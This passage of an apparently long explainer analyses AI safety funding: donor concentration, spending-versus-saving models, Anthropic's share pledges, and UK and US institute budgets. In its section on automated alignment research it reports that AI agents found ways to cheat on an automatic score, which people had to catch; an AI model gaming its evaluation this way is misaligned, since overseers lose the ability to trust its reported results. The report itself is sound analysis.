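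Others reply that advocacy is short of good proposals rather than money. Coefficient's policy team says it spent years looking for right-of-centre groups to fund and had millions of dollars available, but found few that met its bar. Its critics think it found so few because Good Ventures' limited interest in that kind of work discouraged people from starting such groups. Both could be true, since a founder is unlikely to spend a year building an organisation that the largest donor probably won't support.

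Advocacy can also backfire, whereas a failed experiment usually wastes only the money spent on it. A poorly judged campaign may turn one political party against the whole cause, and opponents have already used maps of safety funding to discredit it.

The value of advocacy also depends on research. Balsa wants studies and a draft bill ready for when Congress is willing to change the Jones Act, because there will be little time to write them then. Similarly, persuading a senator to require AI safety audits achieves little if nobody has worked out how to do one. Even a well-designed audit does little good unless a government or company adopts it. Donors should therefore ask whether progress is currently limited more by a lack of research or a lack of advocacy.

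The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures somewhat support the case for advocacy. With another $15 million, it would have given $840,000 to the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm and $290,000 to the centre itself. But Tallinn chose to rely on the fund's recommenders, and he favours restrictions on AI such as speed limits and off-switches. On balance, advocacy looks like the better choice for many individuals who can give to it and know a competent group. That doesn't mean foundations should spend less on research, since most of their money couldn't go to lobbying.

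### Where the donors' money comes from

Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. A group that Coefficient turns down can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Lightcone Commons, but Moskovitz now gives to both. These routes provide a second opinion, because different people evaluate the applications, but less protection if Moskovitz loses interest or loses money.

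Much of the field's funding also depends on the success of AI companies. Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked the next wave of safety funding to two stock-market listings. Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One replied that Claude had estimated 10 percent and that he would have guessed higher.

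If 60 percent of donors' money rose and fell with the value of AI companies, an 80 percent crash in that value would cut total giving by 48 percent, or about $890 million at the 2026 rate. Another of Chen's respondents thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI had stalled. But the cut would still hurt a laboratory that had just doubled its staff, and share prices can fall while the technology keeps improving.

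Having several funders protects an organization less if they could all lose money at the same time. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main backers and presents them as a source of independence and resilience. One of the five is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and another gets support from an industry body for AI companies. This mix protects FAR.AI well if one donor changes its mind, but less well if a crash hits several donors at once.

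The same wealth creates conflicts of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in early 2025 the couple moved that stake, worth about $500 million by November, into a nonprofit vehicle so that any profits would go to philanthropy rather than to them. They would still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. They also fund Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack by agents from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. This could be seen as a conflict, though there is no evidence that it affected the investigation.

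The direction of the bias isn't always obvious. The speed limits and liability laws that Tallinn supports could cost Anthropic money, though strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors.

In October 2026, Coefficient adopted a stronger rule for new investments. According to Manifund, when Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their AI policy work doesn't depend on what those companies are worth. Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027.

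When the shares go to a malaria charity, AI safety loses the work they would have funded, but the loss may be small because Coefficient also gives that charity cash. Suppose Coefficient plans to give the charity $200 million, and the charity receives shares worth $150 million. Coefficient could cut its cash grant to $50 million and spend the other $150 million on AI safety. It would then benefit from a rising share price almost as if it had kept the shares. The rule makes Coefficient independent only if it doesn't adjust its other malaria grants to offset the gift.

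Manifund reports that Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. This policy excludes some of the people most likely to fund AI safety in the next few years. Astralis has well over a dozen donors and says that none dominates.

### What donors publish

An outsider can usually find out whom a donor funded, but it is much harder to learn whether the grants worked.

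| Donor | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A database of grants | Several of its largest 2026 grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Every recommended amount, by track, and what it would fund next | Results of earlier grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | Broad totals | A list of its AI resilience grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Running totals | Most individual grants |
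| Transformative AI Fund | Its predecessor's grants | Its own grants; it has promised a first report by the end of 2026 |

The table shows the situation in early November 2026, according to Manifund. Lightcone Commons has since published a report on its first round. Even a complete list would show only where the money went. Grantees publish papers and annual reports, but they choose what to include, and a good paper doesn't show that the work depended on the grant.

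Donors could make their judgment testable by recording a prediction with each grant. Suppose a donor estimates that each of 20 unrelated projects has a 30 percent chance of producing a method that an AI company adopts within two years. If the estimates are accurate, about six should succeed, and the chance of two or fewer succeeding is less than 4 percent. If only two succeed, the donor was probably too optimistic.

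Reports of failed grants are especially useful to other donors. Balsa reported in its fundraising letter that it had spent about $60,000 on two academic teams without meaningful results so far. It learned that economists at leading universities have so many options that another source of money hardly changes what they work on. That lesson might help a donor who plans to spend much more on fellowships for well-paid machine-learning researchers.

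To learn whether a grant made a difference, a donor also needs to know what happened to similar applicants who didn't get one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could find out with a follow-up survey like the one suggested for the grantmaking.ai round. It could use its curves to identify projects that narrowly won or narrowly missed funding, then compare the two groups a year or two later. If the projects it turned down had done nearly as well with other donors' money, the fund would know that its grants to the narrow winners had added little.

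## Spending now or saving for later

A donor who turns down a proposal can invest the money and make a different grant in a few years. Waiting is better only if investment growth outweighs the fall in what a dollar can achieve and the chance that the money comes too late. As a formula, the donor should wait if

(1 + r)^T × (1 − q) × m > 1

Here r is the yearly return, T is the number of years, q is the chance that the money comes too late, and m is how effective a dollar spent later is compared with a dollar spent today, if it arrives in time.

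For example, $1 million invested for two years at 20 percent a year becomes $1.44 million. Saving is then worthwhile only if a dollar spent later achieves at least 1/1.44, or 69 percent, as much as one spent today. If there is a 30 percent chance that the money comes too late to matter, the $1.44 million is worth $1.008 million on average, and the threshold rises to about 99 percent. The table gives the same threshold for other annual returns over two years.

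| Yearly return | No chance of being too late | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 156% | 174% | 223% |
| 5% | 91% | 101% | 130% |
| 20% | 69% | 77% | 99% |
| 50% | 44% | 49% | 63% |

Few investments return 20 percent a year for long. If the return is 5 percent and there is even a 10 percent chance that the money will come too late, saving is better than spending now only if a dollar does more good later than it does today.

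Money can come too late if a catastrophe has already happened, someone has solved the problem, or companies have settled how they will build the systems that matter.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for saving. It starts from compound interest: at 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a century. Most donors and governments prefer to see benefits soon, so a donor who cares equally about people whenever they live should expect others to spend too much now and too little later.

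*Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models donors who pay for the same good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest versions, the more patient donors give nothing early on and the less patient ones give nothing later.

Suppose two donors with $100 million each support the same cause. The impatient one thinks it should get 10 percent of their combined wealth this year, or $20 million, and the patient one thinks it should get 2 percent, or $4 million. Once the impatient donor has given $20 million, the cause has five times what the patient donor thinks it should get, so the patient donor gives nothing and invests. This reasoning applies to AI safety only if the big donors are spending fast out of impatience. If they are spending fast because they expect powerful AI soon, a patient donor who shares that expectation has no reason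 to hold back.

Donors may also know more later. Suppose only one of two research methods will work, each is equally likely to be the right one, and $1 million spent on the right one is worth 10 units. Guessing now is worth 5 units on average. If a year's wait would reveal the answer, the money earns 20 percent, and there is a 16 percent chance of being too late, waiting is worth about 10 units. But someone has to fund the work that reveals the answer, and that won't happen if every donor waits.

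Even in Trammell's framework, some risks limit how long it makes sense to save, and each works like a discount rate. A government may seize a fund, its trustees may abandon the founder's aims, or humanity may not survive to use it.

Suppose that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, a standard assumption, and that a lone donor values benefits equally whenever they occur. Each year, the donor should then spend a fraction of the remaining money equal to the yearly chance that the money becomes useless. The investment return doesn't affect this fraction, because a higher return makes later dollars more plentiful but each one worth less, and the two effects cancel. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the donor should spend 1 percent a year. If the chance is 30 percent over two years, or about 16 percent a year, the donor should spend about 16 percent a year. Much of the disagreement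 between patient and urgent donors therefore comes from different estimates of how soon the money will become useless.

### A model of AI safety spending

In their post *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model of how fast funders should collectively spend their capital if they want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

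In the main version of the model, unspent money earns interest, and spending builds up stocks of research and of influence over how people develop AI. Spending quickly brings diminishing returns, which is a reason to spread it out. Both stocks also lose value over time, so there is a reason not to build them too early. The chance of success depends on the size of both stocks when AGI arrives, and that date is unknown.

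Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3 percent. In most cases, the best spending schedule did 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the interest, and 15 to 50 percent better than a simple projection of what the field was already doing.

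For a fund with $1 billion, recommended first-year spending ranges from $50 million to $350 million. That range is too wide to set a budget by, and the right amount within it depends heavily on when the donor expects AGI. A perfect schedule is also only modestly better than spending just the interest. A donor who spends only the interest but picks projects that are 15 percent better does about as well as one with a perfect schedule and ordinary projects.

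The model supports spending faster than the field did in 2022, but much of that increase has since happened. Without new figures for donors' capital and for what an additional dollar would achieve, the model can't show that they should speed up further.

### Why donors are speeding up

In its September announcement, Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for spending faster: many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and new donors may soon enter the field. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking is unsure about this timeline and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer. One Coefficient team plans specifically for short timelines, while the others hedge across different arrival dates.

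Coefficient Giving sees the prospect of new donors as a reason for existing donors to act now, because organisations need time to hire and plan before the new money arrives. For example, a new group might be able to use $2 million well in its first year and twice as much each year after that. It could then use $8 million in 2029 if it started in 2027, but only $4 million if it started in 2028. The earlier start would allow $4 million of extra work in 2029, provided that donors funded it.

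New donors also reduce what saved money can achieve. If a dollar does half as much good when the field spends twice as much, saving does more good than giving now only if the savings grow faster than the field's spending. The field is expected to spend roughly $1.85 billion in 2026. Savings that earned 20 percent a year for two years would do less good than giving now if yearly spending passed about $2.7 billion by then, even if the money were certain not to arrive too late. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, expected grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion a year soon, and potentially several billion. This calculation understates the value of saving if the field's capacity grows with its funding, because later dollars would then lose less of their value.

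The main argument for waiting is that fast growth wastes money. Suppose a laboratory gets an extra $10 million. A dollar spent this year does half as much good as a dollar of the laboratory's normal budget, because the new staff have no one to supervise them, while a dollar spent next year does 80 percent as much. Spending now is therefore worth $5 million of normal work. If the money earns a 20 percent return over the year and there is a 16 percent chance that next year is too late, waiting is worth about $8 million.

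The donor can commit the $10 million now and pay most of it next year. If the laboratory trusts that promise, it can recruit supervisors while the money stays invested.

Some preparation is also cheap compared with growth. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth and found investment for a supply chain that could provide many more phones. An AI safety group could similarly choose a second office or train managers before it has the money to double its staff.

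### Buying AI labour later

A donor might also wait because AI systems could soon do much of the research. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor cover this idea in *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They discuss why it could be valuable to spend philanthropic money on AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems would rapidly make AI itself more capable. Their goals go beyond preventing an AI takeover, so the money might go to other problems too. They also suggest that wealthy donors consider letting others direct much of their giving, which might help if decisions have to be made in weeks.

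Better AI labour raises m in the timing rule. If a dollar buys three times as much good research in two years as now, $1 million saved at 20 percent a year funds about three times as much in expectation as $1 million spent today, even with a 30 percent chance of being too late. Earlier arrival of powerful AI usually weakens the case for saving, but it also makes cheap AI labour available sooner.

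In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic tested AI agents on the safety problem of training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, without holding the strong model back. Two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23 percent of the performance lost to weak teaching. Nine copies of Claude then worked for about 800 hours in total and recovered 97 percent. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, compared with nearly $200 an hour for a researcher who costs $350,000 a year.

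The test shows that agents can already do some safety research cheaply. But Anthropic chose a problem with an automatic score, which let the agents try many ideas and compare them immediately, and much safety research has no such score. The agents also found ways to cheat on the scoring, which people had to catch, and their best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Agent time may cost a ninth as much per hour as a researcher's, but a result that people can trust could cost far more than the hourly comparison suggests.

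The low price is also a reason to buy some AI labour now. Saving helps only if donors can later buy agents that are better or cheaper than today's, and they may not be able to when it matters. During an intelligence explosion, AI companies would want the same chips for their own research and for customers, and might keep their best models to themselves, so even a donor with plenty of cash could find nothing to buy.

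Future AI agents will also need people who can choose good questions and check the answers, and those people take years to train. In Gan's model, waiting can be better than doing safety research early only if that research becomes more than about three times as productive. A donor who expects such an improvement could reasonably save part of a budget for AI labour, but should spend another part now on training supervisors and designing experiments. Contracting for compute in advance would reduce the risk of having money but no chips.

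### The FTX collapse

Donors who save and grantees who wait for promised money both risk the money disappearing, as happened with the FTX Future Fund in 2022. The fund opened that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business and aimed to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million, some of it for AI safety. In November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

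When FTX went bankrupt, many grantees lost payments they had planned around. Some also had to return money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover earlier payments for its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. A grantee could therefore have to repay a grant it had already spent on salaries.

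The loss also affected projects that had never dealt with FTX. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future, then resumed in January 2023 with a higher bar for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund also raised its bar. FTX collapsed in the same year that Open Philanthropy, another of the field's largest sources of money, became poorer. The share price of Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, fell by almost two-thirds in 2022.

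Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A group can also protect itself by keeping several months' costs in the bank and not making permanent hires before promised money arrives. The collapse also showed that savings are most valuable when other funders have less to give. In early 2023, a donor who had kept $1 million outside cryptocurrency and technology shares could fund projects that would have found money easily a year before.

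### Anthropic's listing

The next wave of funding is expected to come mainly from shares in AI companies. Anthropic (2026) confirmed that its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a public offering at $83 a share. The company received about $91.6 billion from the offering before fees, and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to technology companies. That money is for the business, and the charitable funding would come from shares that the company, its founders and its employees have set aside or pledged.

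The table values these shares at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November. It uses figures that Canelakes (2026) collected in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, with the employee and founder rows adjusted to that price.

| Source | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Company has contributed the shares; no timetable for giving |
| Employee pledges and company match | about $70 billion | An estimate; most shares still locked up |
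| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | about $118 billion | Not legally binding |

Much of this money may never go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund is meant to increase AI's benefits for humanity, and its first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The founders haven't decided who will receive their donations or when, and the prospectus calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

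Anthropic employees are the most likely source of new safety funding. About half take part in the company's donation programme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge and one for each that newer staff pledge. UA.News reports on interviews suggesting the money will probably go to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety research.

If a tenth of the $70 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $700 million a year, raising total donations from about $1.85 billion to $2.55 billion. If 30 percent went to AI safety over five years, it would add $4.2 billion a year and more than triple the total. In the first case, money saved for two years at a 20 percent annual return would do slightly more good than money spent now, unless the chance of its coming too late was above about 4 percent. In the second, a later dollar would do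 less than a third as much good as a dollar today, so spending now would clearly be better.

Little of the money is available yet. Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027.

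Anthropic's founders must generally wait to transfer their shares until the company's third-quarter results in 2027 or 18 November 2027, whichever comes first. They can transfer up to 29 percent of their holdings earlier, by mid-May at the latest, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Shares can also sit for years in donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement. These funds let donors give up money for charity now and choose the recipients later.

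The larger forecasts depend on OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Stan reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies went public. The American Conservative's *Anthropic Completes Biggest IPO in History* reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. A safety group that plans to double its staff in early 2027 therefore needs money from donors who already have it.

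### Why AI shares are a risky way to save

The value of the pledges changes every trading day. TechCrunch estimated that the Public Benefit Fund, the employee pledges and the match were together worth $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. Canelakes calculated that they were worth about $144 billion by the following Monday. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

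Larger falls are common after big listings. In a study of 32 of the largest, more than half of the companies' shares fell by at least 50 percent at some point in the first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). At half the offer price, the same pledges would be worth about $68 billion. The end of the lock-ups adds to the risk because many holders can then sell at about the same time. Up to 1.6 billion shares could become eligible for sale in the first 76 days, Financial Express reported, though nobody knows how many holders will sell.

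Many donors' wealth depends on AI shares, so when the shares rise, donors have more to give and each extra dollar does less. The opposite happens when the shares fall. The table shows the effect with invented numbers for $1 million held in AI shares for two years.

| | AI shares rise | AI shares fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% |
| The $1 million becomes | $2.40 million | $0.48 million |
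| What a dollar does, compared with today | 50% | 120% |
| Value in today's dollars | $1.20 million | $0.58 million |

The shares grow to $1.44 million on average, as in the first example, but they are worth only $0.89 million in today's dollars because the donor has the most money when it is least useful. A safe investment earning 5 percent a year would be worth $0.94 million despite its much lower return, but that is still less than the $1 million the donor could spend now.

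Some donors argue for the opposite approach, known as mission hedging. If AI companies do well, powerful AI may be closer and safety research more urgent, so a donor should want more money in that case. If a dollar did 120 percent as much after AI shares rose and 50 percent as much after they fell, the AI shares in the example would be worth $1.56 million, and holding them would be the best choice.

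The disagreement is over whether urgency raises the value of a dollar more than the extra donations lower it. Mission hedging made good sense when few donors owned AI shares. It makes less sense now that many do, because the field will already have far more money if AI companies thrive and far less if they crash. Donors who are free to sell should probably move some of their savings into investments that don't depend on AI. Employees who can't sell until spring can at least avoid promising a fixed number of dollars. A group expecting their gifts can check whether it would survive on half the amount.

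## How governments decide what to spend

Ministers and legislators set government agencies' budgets in advance and for fixed periods, so agencies can rarely wait for a better opportunity or approve a grant within days, as donors can. Public funding for AI safety research also depends on several rounds of bargaining, each with different competing uses for the money. A finance ministry may weigh all research against hospitals, while a science department may weigh a safety institute against a supercomputer for weather forecasts.

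### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute studies what advanced AI can do and develops ways to reduce its risks. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its money arrives in five steps:

1. The Treasury sets a total for research in a Spending Review, which fixes budgets for several years. According to UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the largest public research funder), the 2025 review provided £86 billion for 2026–27 to 2029–30. Research competes here with every other public service and with lower taxes.
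2. The Treasury divides that total between departments. DSIT received £58.5 billion, and the rest went to research elsewhere in government.
3. DSIT divides its share between organisations. In the plans that DSIT (2025) published, UKRI gets £38.6 billion, European programmes £8.7 billion, the UK Space Agency £2.8 billion and the AI Security Institute £240 million, or 0.4 percent of the department's research budget.
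4. The Institute also competes with other AI projects. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* places the £240 million within £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, which also pays for a twentyfold expansion of public research computing and a Sovereign AI Unit costing up to £500 million.
5. Parliament votes each year on the department's spending limits and on DSIT's cash needs. For 2026–27, DSIT sought £242.3 million more for day-to-day spending than in its final budget for the previous year. It attributed much of the rise to government digital services.

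The Institute's budget is shrinking slightly. DSIT allocated it £66 million in 2025–26 and plans to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, which the department says is enough to maintain current operations. With inflation of 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would be worth £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices. Over the same four years, UKRI will put £1.6 billion directly into AI, its biggest single area of investment, according to the UK government. Some of that may support safety research, but it has no separate budget line for safety.

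These are plans, and DSIT warns that they may not match what it finally spends, because it intends to move money between years and away from programmes that underspend or underperform. The Institute could gain money if another programme starts late, or lose it if ministers prefer something else.

DSIT also estimates that each pound of public research spending produces £8 of net benefit in the long run. If that were true of the next pound as well as the average one, the Institute's £60 million would need to produce £480 million a year to justify taking money from other research. If a life is valued at £2 million, the Institute would meet that standard by lowering the risk of death for each of Britain's 69 million people by about 3.5 in a million, but nobody has measured whether it does.

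### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it, and it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement. Its budget also takes five steps:

1. NIST sends a proposal to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House budget office. CAISI competes here with NIST's other laboratories. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would add $16 million to CAISI's base of $11 million, while cutting quantum science by $30 million, biotechnology by $20 million and basic measurement research by $53 million.
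2. The president sends Congress a request for the whole government. For 2027 it would reduce NIST from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Two-thirds of that reduction comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added.
3. Committees in the House and Senate write their own bills, and members lobby them. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), for example, House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work.
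4. The two chambers agree on a final bill and the president signs it.
5. The agency spends the money within the limits Congress has set.

The same appropriations bill funds NIST, the rest of the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the main science agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the Senate version at $81.1 billion, including $24.9 billion for NASA and $11.5 billion for the FBI. NIST also competes for money with the 2030 census, which gets substantial extra funding in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The $27 million requested for CAISI would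 be 0.03 percent of the Senate total.

CAISI competes for money most directly with other programmes inside NIST. The president wanted to end a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers, but the House committee kept it. The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the president requested (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the cut from 2026 at $119 million. So Congress may give NIST more overall than the president requested and still leave less for its researchers.

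The president's budget request is a poor guide to what Congress appropriates. For 2026, the administration asked for a 57 percent cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. Congress cut the agency's budget by nearly 4 percent, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports the same pattern across several agencies.

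Small differences in wording also affect how much an agency must spend. For 2026, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of it to CAISI, as Federal Budget IQ reported. NIST therefore has to spend at least $55 million on AI research, but it can give CAISI less than $10 million.

A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call (2026). The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. But authorising money only permits Congress to provide it, and the appropriators could still give CAISI $10 million or nothing. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. He withdrew an amendment proposing that amount because nobody yet knew what the centre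 would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The table keeps requests, appropriations and obligations apart. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, such as a signed contract.

| Fiscal year | NIST's AI line | Obligated from that line | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51.0M appropriated | $38.2M | $10M appropriated |
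| 2026 | $56.0M appropriated | $70.0M (NIST's estimate) | up to $10M appropriated |
| 2027 | $73.0M requested | not yet known | $27M requested |

Official figures for CAISI's funding differ by about $1 million. NIST counts a base of $11 million, while Congress specified up to $10 million. Gates and Szakal give the 2027 request as $28 million. None of these figures is CAISI's actual spending, which NIST's tables don't separate from spending on NIST's other AI work.

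In 2025 NIST obligated 75 percent of its AI money, compared with 97 percent of its quantum money and 98 percent of its biotechnology money. Staffing in all three areas was about 83 percent of the number of positions, so unfilled jobs can't fully explain the difference. NIST could carry unspent money forward, which is probably why it expected to obligate more in 2026 than Congress appropriated that year. The lower rate for AI is a reason to check how quickly CAISI could use a tenfold increase.

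### What the November 2026 elections changed

By the start of December, the elections had changed who would write future budgets but had not affected CAISI's current budget. Congress had passed no regular spending bills when the 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October. A temporary law funds the government until 11 December, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that the military programmes it covers stay largely at 2026 levels. If the same rule applies to CAISI, it has about $10 million a year to spend, rather than the $27 million the president requested.

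According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five bills in mid-November, but its chair hadn't said when members would debate them. The two parties also had to agree on total spending. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported that the White House asked for exceptions in the next temporary funding law to spend more on munitions, a new battleship and missile defence. Congress could make a similar exception for CAISI, but CAISI would have to compete with those requests for attention.

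Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members take office in January. If Congress passes another temporary spending law that runs into 2027, they will help decide the rest of that year's spending. If the current Congress settles that spending in December, the new members' first full budget will be for the year starting in October 2027.

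Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, therefore argues that CAISI's best chance is a bill that keeps the government open, because a president can't easily veto one. That seems right. Even $100 million for CAISI would be 0.12 percent of the Senate's $81.1 billion bill. That amount would be harder to fund if appropriators held NIST's laboratories to $725 million, because it would then be 14 percent of the laboratories' budget.

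### Canada and the European Union

Canada's 2024 budget promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, as part of a C$2.4 billion AI package that included about C$2 billion for computing power. The institute's budget, which averages C$10 million a year, is easy to compare with CAISI's, but Canadian research councils may also fund safety work through general grants.

The EU AI Office is harder to compare. It is part of the European Commission and oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission pays the office's staff from its administrative budget and supports AI projects through wider programmes such as Digital Europe and Horizon Europe. None of these has a separate line for AI safety research. A careful count would therefore list the EU's spending on it as "undisclosed", because the office's total spending also covers regulation.

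### Pooled money

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools public money with contributions from companies and donors. Manifund lists Amazon's cloud business and the donor group Halcyon Futures as backers, in addition to those named earlier. The fund totals at least £27 million, more than five months of the Institute's planned budget. The Institute's Challenge Fund is much smaller, at £5 million, and offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

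Its size doesn't show how much research it adds. Since the backers haven't published their shares, the example below uses invented ones.

| Backer | Contribution | Would have gone to safety research anyway | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | £10M | £4M | £6M |
| Companies | £12M | £6M | £6M |
| Donors | £5M | £5M | £0 |
| Total | £27M | £15M | £12M |

In this example the pool adds less than half of its headline amount, but it might still improve how the other £15 million is spent. If pooling let one team of experts choose better projects, making that money 20 percent more valuable, the gain would be worth another £3 million.

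Pooling money is most likely to add research when a project helps several companies but isn't worth the full cost to any of them. Suppose a test for deceptive behaviour costs £6 million and is worth £2 million to each of five companies. No company would pay for it alone, but the test is worth £10 million to the five combined. If one company valued the same test at £8 million, it would probably pay for it without pooling.

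The government can find out whether contributions add to companies' existing spending by asking each company what it spent on outside safety research before and after joining. It can also require contributions to come on top of what the company spent before. The planned fall in the Institute's budget, from £66 million to £60 million, is only weak evidence that private money is replacing public money, because DSIT may have other reasons for the cut.

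AI Forge is an American programme that involves two public agencies, NSF and DARPA (the Defense Department's research agency), which get their money from different bills. NSF shares a bill with NIST, NASA and the FBI, so its part of AI Forge competes with them for funding, while DARPA's part competes with weapons. Counting only CAISI's $10 million as American public spending on AI safety leaves out both parts. If NSF pays for its part by funding fewer of its usual AI safety grants, the programme adds less to the field than it appears to.

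The Defense Department also plans much larger AI spending that has little to do with safety research. The administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 1,700 times the request for CAISI.

### What Nvidia's pledge costs Nvidia

In October 2026, Nvidia pledged an in-kind contribution of computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years. The cost to Nvidia depends on what it would otherwise do with the chips. Suppose that making and running them costs 40 percent of the stated value, and running them alone costs 10 percent.

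| What Nvidia would otherwise do | Cost of the pledge |
|---|---|
| Leave existing chips idle | $25M |
| Not make the chips | $100M |
| Sell the same computing time at full price | $250M |

The last row is the most accurate while customers are waiting for chips. But the pledge lasts five years, and Nvidia could provide more of the computing power when demand is weak. Its net cost may also be lower if researchers build their tools around its chips and the British government sees it as a partner.

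The value of the pledge also depends on which year's prices are used. Suppose Nvidia promised a fixed amount of computing, worth $50 million a year at 2026 prices, and the price of that computing then fell by 25 percent a year. By the fifth year, the same computing would be worth about $16 million, and the whole five-year pledge would be worth about $153 million when delivered. If Nvidia instead promised $50 million of computing at each year's prices, researchers would get more computing every year.

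To researchers, the pledge is worth what they would have paid for the parts they can use. At $200,000 of compute per researcher, as in the earlier example, $50 million a year would supply 250 people. If Britain has only 100 researchers ready to do this work, most of the compute will do little good unless someone also funds salaries. A government that accepts the pledge should therefore budget for people as well. It should also not use the $250 million as a reason to cut the Institute's cash, because the Institute can't use compute to pay its staff.

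### Appraising CAISI's increase

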